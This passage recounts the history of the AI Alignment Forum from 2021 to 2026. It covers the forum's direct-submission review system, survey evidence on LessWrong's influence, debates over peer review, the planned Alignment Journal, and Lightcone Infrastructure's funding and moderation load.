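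Hase found the argument about numbers plausible for 2018 but asked whether it still held. He proposed splitting the forum into one channel for members and another for new contributors, so that members could find good work without going to LessWrong. Habryka was willing to reconsider the relationship if he could hire a dedicated team, but he did not expect a big change before then.

### Direct submission from August 2021

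At first Habryka opposed letting outsiders submit work directly, because people might spend dozens of hours on a post, wait days without a response and then learn that the forum did not want it. He thought trial memberships would also cause resentment when they ended. He estimated that giving feedback on every submission would take two or three people working full time, and he thought rejecting work without a reason would make authors angry.

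Hase answered that the existing system already rejected people without giving a reason. Hase argued that if the team promised a one-sentence explanation and gave one, authors might disagree with it but would have no cause to feel cheated. By the end of the exchange, Habryka was proposing a review queue with a limit of three working days. He thought the team could probably meet the limit, and planned to reverse the change if it couldn't. Another reader suggested having forum members share the reviewing, but Habryka wanted the team to do it alone for a few months first to see what problems came up.

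The new system began in August 2021. Non-members could now write posts and comments on the forum itself, and the team promised to accept or reject each one within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. Whatever the team decided, the piece appeared on LessWrong immediately, where anyone could discuss it and its author could edit it. This addressed Habryka's worry about authors waiting in silence, and reviewers could use the LessWrong discussion to help them decide. For example, a post that several forum members were already discussing there probably belonged on the forum.

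The team put these terms in a notice on the AI Alignment Forum for people who were not full members. The notice was useful because one member had said, in the discussion of Hase's complaint, that they had never noticed the forum's introductory post. The announcement was easier to miss than the notice. One reader pointed out that its title, *Welcome & FAQ!*, didn't indicate that outsiders could now submit work.

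The change largely met Hase's complaint that outsiders could only post on LessWrong and hope. They could now ask for a decision by a set date and were entitled to a brief reason. The team's *Welcome & FAQ!* also stated the standard for membership more plainly. An invitation was likely only once several members were excited about someone's writing, and working on alignment professionally was not enough, even for people doing great work. The FAQ still gave no acceptance rate or examples and offered no way to appeal. Because the standard depended on existing members' enthusiasm, a researcher whose approach few of them shared would probably still find it harder to get in.

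The new rules kept the forum tied to LessWrong. An academic who did not want to publish on LessWrong could now submit work from the forum's own page, but it would still be posted to LessWrong, and would appear only there if the reviewers rejected it. Habryka had considered letting authors choose to publish on the forum or nowhere, but decided that this would be messy. He acknowledged that his preferred system would strengthen the association between the two sites and that this might be a disadvantage.

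## The forum's place in a larger field, 2022 to 2026

In the 2021 FAQ, the team called the forum "a single online hub" for discussing every idea about aligning very powerful AI, and hoped it would serve as the field's archive and library. In its 2024 appeal, Lightcone Infrastructure similarly described LessWrong as the central discussion and publication platform for a large group of people who study the problems of AI development. All forum posts also appear on LessWrong, so this description covers both sites.

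Lightcone's most direct evidence was that most of the high-quality alignment research on LessWrong appears nowhere else. If so, a researcher who ignores the site will miss good work. But Lightcone gave no figure for how much of the field's good work is on the site.

Some of its testimonials described how posts had influenced readers. John Wentworth, an independent researcher who had talked to newcomers, said he would not be surprised if most people who entered alignment between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one post, Eliezer Yudkowsky's "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Adam Shimi, another researcher, said he made everyone he mentored study a 2021 post by Andrew Critch on how a world with many AI systems could go wrong.

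### The Open Philanthropy surveys

Two surveys by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provide better evidence than testimonials. About 200 people answered the first in 2020 and about 350 the second in 2023. According to Rose, the grant-maker who wrote up the first survey, most invitations went to people whom the staff or their advisers knew and expected to do an unusual amount of good. Many worked on AI safety, but the surveys also covered other global catastrophic risks.

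In 2020, respondents rated how far each of 34 organisations, works and discussion platforms had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into points, such as 3 for "helped" and -1 for "slightly hindered", and gave more weight to people whose work it expected to matter most. It then estimated how much each organisation had spent per point. LessWrong 2.0 had the second-lowest figure, $46, compared with $88 for 80,000 Hours, $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its EA Forum, and $273 for the Center for Applied Rationality. The lowest was $9 for SPARC, a mostly volunteer-run programme, but that estimate ignored the value of volunteers' time.

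Respondents to the 2023 survey were asked to name the four influences that had mattered most. Open Philanthropy rounded the counts to the nearest five. Oliver Habryka then divided some of these counts by rough estimates of the organisations' spending.

| Influence (selected) | Times named in a top four | Times named per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | 125 | 6.4 |
| University groups | 90 | 5.0 |
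| Effective altruism conferences (EAG and EAGx) | 70 | 3.6 |
| Open Philanthropy | 60 | no estimate |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 45 | no estimate |
| LessWrong, without Yudkowsky's writing | 40 | 6.8, together with Lightcone's other work |
| Lightcone's other work | 15 | included above |

About one respondent in nine named LessWrong, and more than one in three named 80,000 Hours. LessWrong's real share is probably higher, because many people read Yudkowsky there, but adding the LessWrong and Yudkowsky rows would double-count anyone who named both. Lightcone's narrow lead over 80,000 Hours in the last column means little, because rounding alone could reverse it and Habryka himself called the calculation an abuse of numbers.

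Rose commented on the results in late 2024, under Lightcone's appeal. Rose thought LessWrong and the forum had helped greatly to bring people and knowledge into AI safety, and were the main place on the public internet for detailed discussion of research agendas. Rose had worked on several grants to Lightcone, but felt no personal debt to the site and had found its culture less congenial than some other donors did.

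Rose also pointed out that the surveys were bad at detecting harm. Open Philanthropy had asked about negative effects, but people LessWrong had put off the field were unlikely to have been invited to respond. The answers were also not anonymous to Open Philanthropy. Someone could accept all the figures and still believe that the same discussions would have gone better on another platform.

The claim that the forum is the main venue has two further problems. The published figures have no separate entry for the forum, so nobody can tell how much of LessWrong's score came from it. The survey questions were also about what had helped people's careers and work, not where they publish or read research. Rose's statement about the main place for discussion was a common-sense judgement offered alongside the data.

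One donor to Lightcone had learned on LessWrong to think seriously about advanced AI, but expected the site to matter less in future because the subject had become popular and there were now many other places to discuss it.

### Second thoughts about a central forum

By 2023, the people running the forum were also describing it more modestly. In a discussion of LessWrong's norms, one reader found it odd that forum submissions still appeared on LessWrong automatically. The reader argued that expecting LessWrong writers to know "the sequences", Yudkowsky's early essays on reasoning, in effect meant expecting the same of anyone who wanted to post about interpretability on the forum.

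Someone who helped run the site replied that the forum was "never intended as the central place for all AI Alignment discussion". When it was founded, practically everyone in the field had read those essays, and the goal was simply to have some public place to talk. The field was now much bigger, and this person rather wished that alignment researchers had another forum to go to, which would leave the team freer to build a culture on shared assumptions. Within months, the team might rename the forum, start a broader one that could stand more on its own, or close the forum and let others fill the gap.

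The reply is hard to reconcile with the "single online hub" of the 2021 FAQ, or with the launch post's aim of coordinating the whole field. It may describe what the founders privately expected, but their public aims were more ambitious.

Another reader wanted a venue between the two sites, complaining that people like them were not allowed to post on the forum and that medium-quality alignment posts got lost on LessWrong. Others replied that LessWrong had recently received many very poor posts, which made them skim more and read less by new authors.

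The forum stayed open and kept the same name and public description. Readers of the 2021 FAQ had asked the team to add newer material to its reading list, such as the AGI Safety Fundamentals course. A later commenter said the list had become even more outdated, since it had nothing on interpretability and Paul Christiano's research had moved far beyond iterated amplification. The team agreed, promising in one reply to use more or less any paragraph a reader sent in and saying in another that a lot of good work had come out in the past year and a half.

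In August 2026, the AI Alignment Forum still recommended the same four sequences. Its FAQ still listed the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024, among the organisations supporting alignment research, and still gave the membership as 50 to 100. That number is just as likely to be out of date as current. If it is current, the membership is at most a sixth the size of the technical safety workforce, which was estimated at roughly 600 full-time equivalents in 2025.

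The field has grown far beyond such numbers. The UK AI Security Institute says its Alignment Project, a research fund with several partners, received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries in its first round. The fund chose 60 projects in subjects including mathematics, learning theory and economics.

### An attempt to review forum posts

The launch post gave faster and more comprehensive peer review as one reason to prefer a forum to a journal. Four years later, many researchers were telling the LessWrong team that the field needed more review. *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), a call on LessWrong, asked them to try reviewing in the LessWrong Review, an annual exercise in which users vote on older posts and write assessments of them. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts from 2021. The call explained that the team had hesitated to create anything more official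 because the field had no agreed standards of quality and nobody had time to maintain it.

The call mentioned Rohin Shah among those who had raised the subject, and he replied that he was not optimistic. He thought a lot of alignment work was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them. In his view, reviewers could fix this only if they reasoned better than the authors, which he did not expect. He also thought most reviews would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of research was worth pursuing. He wanted reviewers to check the details, as academic referees usually do, so that he would know how far to trust the evidence. In his experience, commenters on the forum and LessWrong were not very good at this, and often did not know enough machine learning to judge a technical paper.

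One reader objected that reviewers do not have to be better than authors, as long as they make different mistakes. Shah agreed that he had overstated the point but still doubted that reviewers would catch the errors. Another participant thought it self-defeating to complain about poor reasoning and then refuse to review it. This person argued that reviewing could build up year by year, and that the forum could publish its top-voted posts in something like a journal, with short reviews, including dissenting ones.

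Shah did review other people's work, but mostly papers, and he sent his comments privately to the authors. He estimated that making them public would take perhaps ten times as much work, because he would have to write for readers with very different backgrounds and meet a higher standard. A similar problem had led him to move a discussion into private messages in 2019. The timing of the LessWrong Review made it worse, because the posts were already a year or two old and, as the supporter of reviewing acknowledged, detailed criticism is probably most useful soon after publication.

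A forum makes it easy to publish a review, but an expert still has to spend hours writing it and gets little in return. The exchange revealed this problem, which the launch post had overlooked.

### The Alignment Journal

Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues are now trying to solve this problem by paying reviewers. In *An Alignment Journal*, their April 2026 plan for a new journal, they argued that existing venues all fell short. Traditional journals were slow and often unfamiliar with alignment, and machine learning conferences overvalued short-term performance gains. Online forums published very quickly, and a few pieces on them received deep scrutiny. But feedback was extremely uneven and hard for outsiders to interpret, and less popular work often got no thorough expert review. Academic institutions also gave researchers no credit for reviewing on a forum.

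Riedel and colleagues planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Under one possible scheme, a reviewer would earn $100 plus $20 a page, or twice that for an excellent review, and another $100 for each week the review arrived before a four-week deadline. Writing a public summary would add $300. A reviewer who delivered an excellent review of a 20-page paper two weeks early and was chosen to write the summary would therefore earn $1,500.

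The summary, or "reviewer abstract", is meant to preserve the useful part of a confidential review. Readers learn very little about what the reviewers thought of a paper from a conference's decision to accept it, while an open discussion can be long and defensive. The reviewer would write one to three paragraphs explaining the paper's strengths and weaknesses and who should read it. Authors who could not accept the wording could withdraw the paper.

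The organisers had tested both ideas on the proceedings of the 2025 ODYSSEY conference, at a cost of about $850 per paper. They had worried about fights over the abstracts, but there were very few. The first reports arrived promptly, though reviewers were slower to answer authors afterwards. The organisers also listed risks of paying reviewers. Editors might favour their friends, academics might distrust the arrangement, and many government employees could not take the money.

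The journal will cover much less than the forum does. *The Alignment Journal*, a 2026 announcement of its editors and scope, asks for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. Experiments are welcome if they test such a claim. The editors will reject most benchmark papers without review, along with tests of AI models that make no theoretical advance and interpretability results that only report what someone found in a model. They are also unlikely to consider papers on AI governance for now. The preferred topics include decision theory and agent foundations, which were central to MIRI's forum in 2015, as well as economics-related fields such as mechanism design.

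The journal's choice of editors suggests that it may reach researchers the forum does not. The eight senior editors include professors at MIT, Stanford and University College London, and the biographies of at least four of them do not link to a forum profile. Christiano is on the advisory board.

The journal's organisers had first hoped to take submissions from April 2026 at the earliest. In September, it was still accepting papers only by invitation. It planned to open to everyone in October, but it is unclear whether it did. Even if the journal succeeds, it will supplement the forum more than replace it. Authors must post a preprint first, and the organisers intended to announce submissions on the forum, among other places, so that interested researchers could volunteer to review them. One of the managing editors hoped to cut the time from submission to publication to about a month, which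 would be very fast for a journal, though still slower than posting on a website.

### Where alignment research appears now

Alignment researchers now publish in many places. The Transformer article *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes arXiv, a server for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, as the usual choice for machine learning researchers of all kinds. Transformer is an AI publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. Some alignment researchers publish first or mainly on LessWrong. AI companies do a growing share of safety research, but from about 2022 some of them, including OpenAI and DeepMind, tightened their control over what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee recalled policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering.

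Researchers also meet in person more often. The *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) followed events in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco. People who compile surveys of the field still go through every post on the forum, but they also search arXiv, conference pages, workshops and the papers of individual researchers.

Transformer praised LessWrong and the forum for detailed, good-faith and quick discussion that is rare in traditional venues. It also described them as part of a closed community whose ideas got too little outside scrutiny, and cited the forum's strict membership rules. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, had asked researchers outside academia why they did not publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They typically said that they did not know how to write such papers, that they were too busy, or that they already worked with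 everyone they wanted to talk to, which is also a reason not to post on a public forum.

The forum's published rules have not changed since August 2021, but the team now applies them under different conditions. *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone* (Habryka, 2025), Lightcone's December 2025 appeal, reported that new content submitted to LessWrong had more than tripled that year. Much of it broke the site's policy on AI-generated writing. Chatbots were sending hundreds or thousands of people a day to LessWrong as a good place to discuss AI, and were also helping people write large numbers of poor submissions. The team built tools to detect AI-generated text and a new moderation screen that cut processing time by about 40%.

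Under the 2021 rules, anything a non-member submits to the forum appears on LessWrong immediately, whatever the forum's reviewers decide. This probably no longer holds for everyone, because LessWrong now rejects many posts by newcomers. There is also far more weak writing to keep out now, which strengthens the case for a restricted forum.

LessWrong itself was busier than ever in 2025, with 4.2 million users, 22 million page views and nearly twice as many visitors as the year before. The appeal included no separate figures for the forum. None of the year's three largest programming projects was specifically for the forum, though it shares the code that the team spent about eight months of staff time rebuilding.

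The forum also depends on Lightcone's finances. Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned in 2025, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. About $1.7 million went to LessWrong and other projects. The rest went to Lighthaven, its conference venue in Berkeley, including $1 million in mortgage interest owed from 2024. Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and hoped to raise $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut the organisation down and sell Lighthaven. He promised to find a good home for LessWrong's content, but did not expect to run the site himself on a much smaller budget.

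Coefficient Giving no longer funded Lightcone, which left the Survival and Flourishing Fund as its only big institutional backer. One critic, Mikhail Samin, advised against donating, partly because he thought LessWrong could be run for much less than Lightcone spends. If he is right, the two sites could survive without Lightcone, provided that someone else took them on. By June 2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a page on the donation platform Every.org, showed $1,457,155 in gifts. That was short of the $2 million goal but just above the level at which Habryka had expected to close, even without counting donations made elsewhere.
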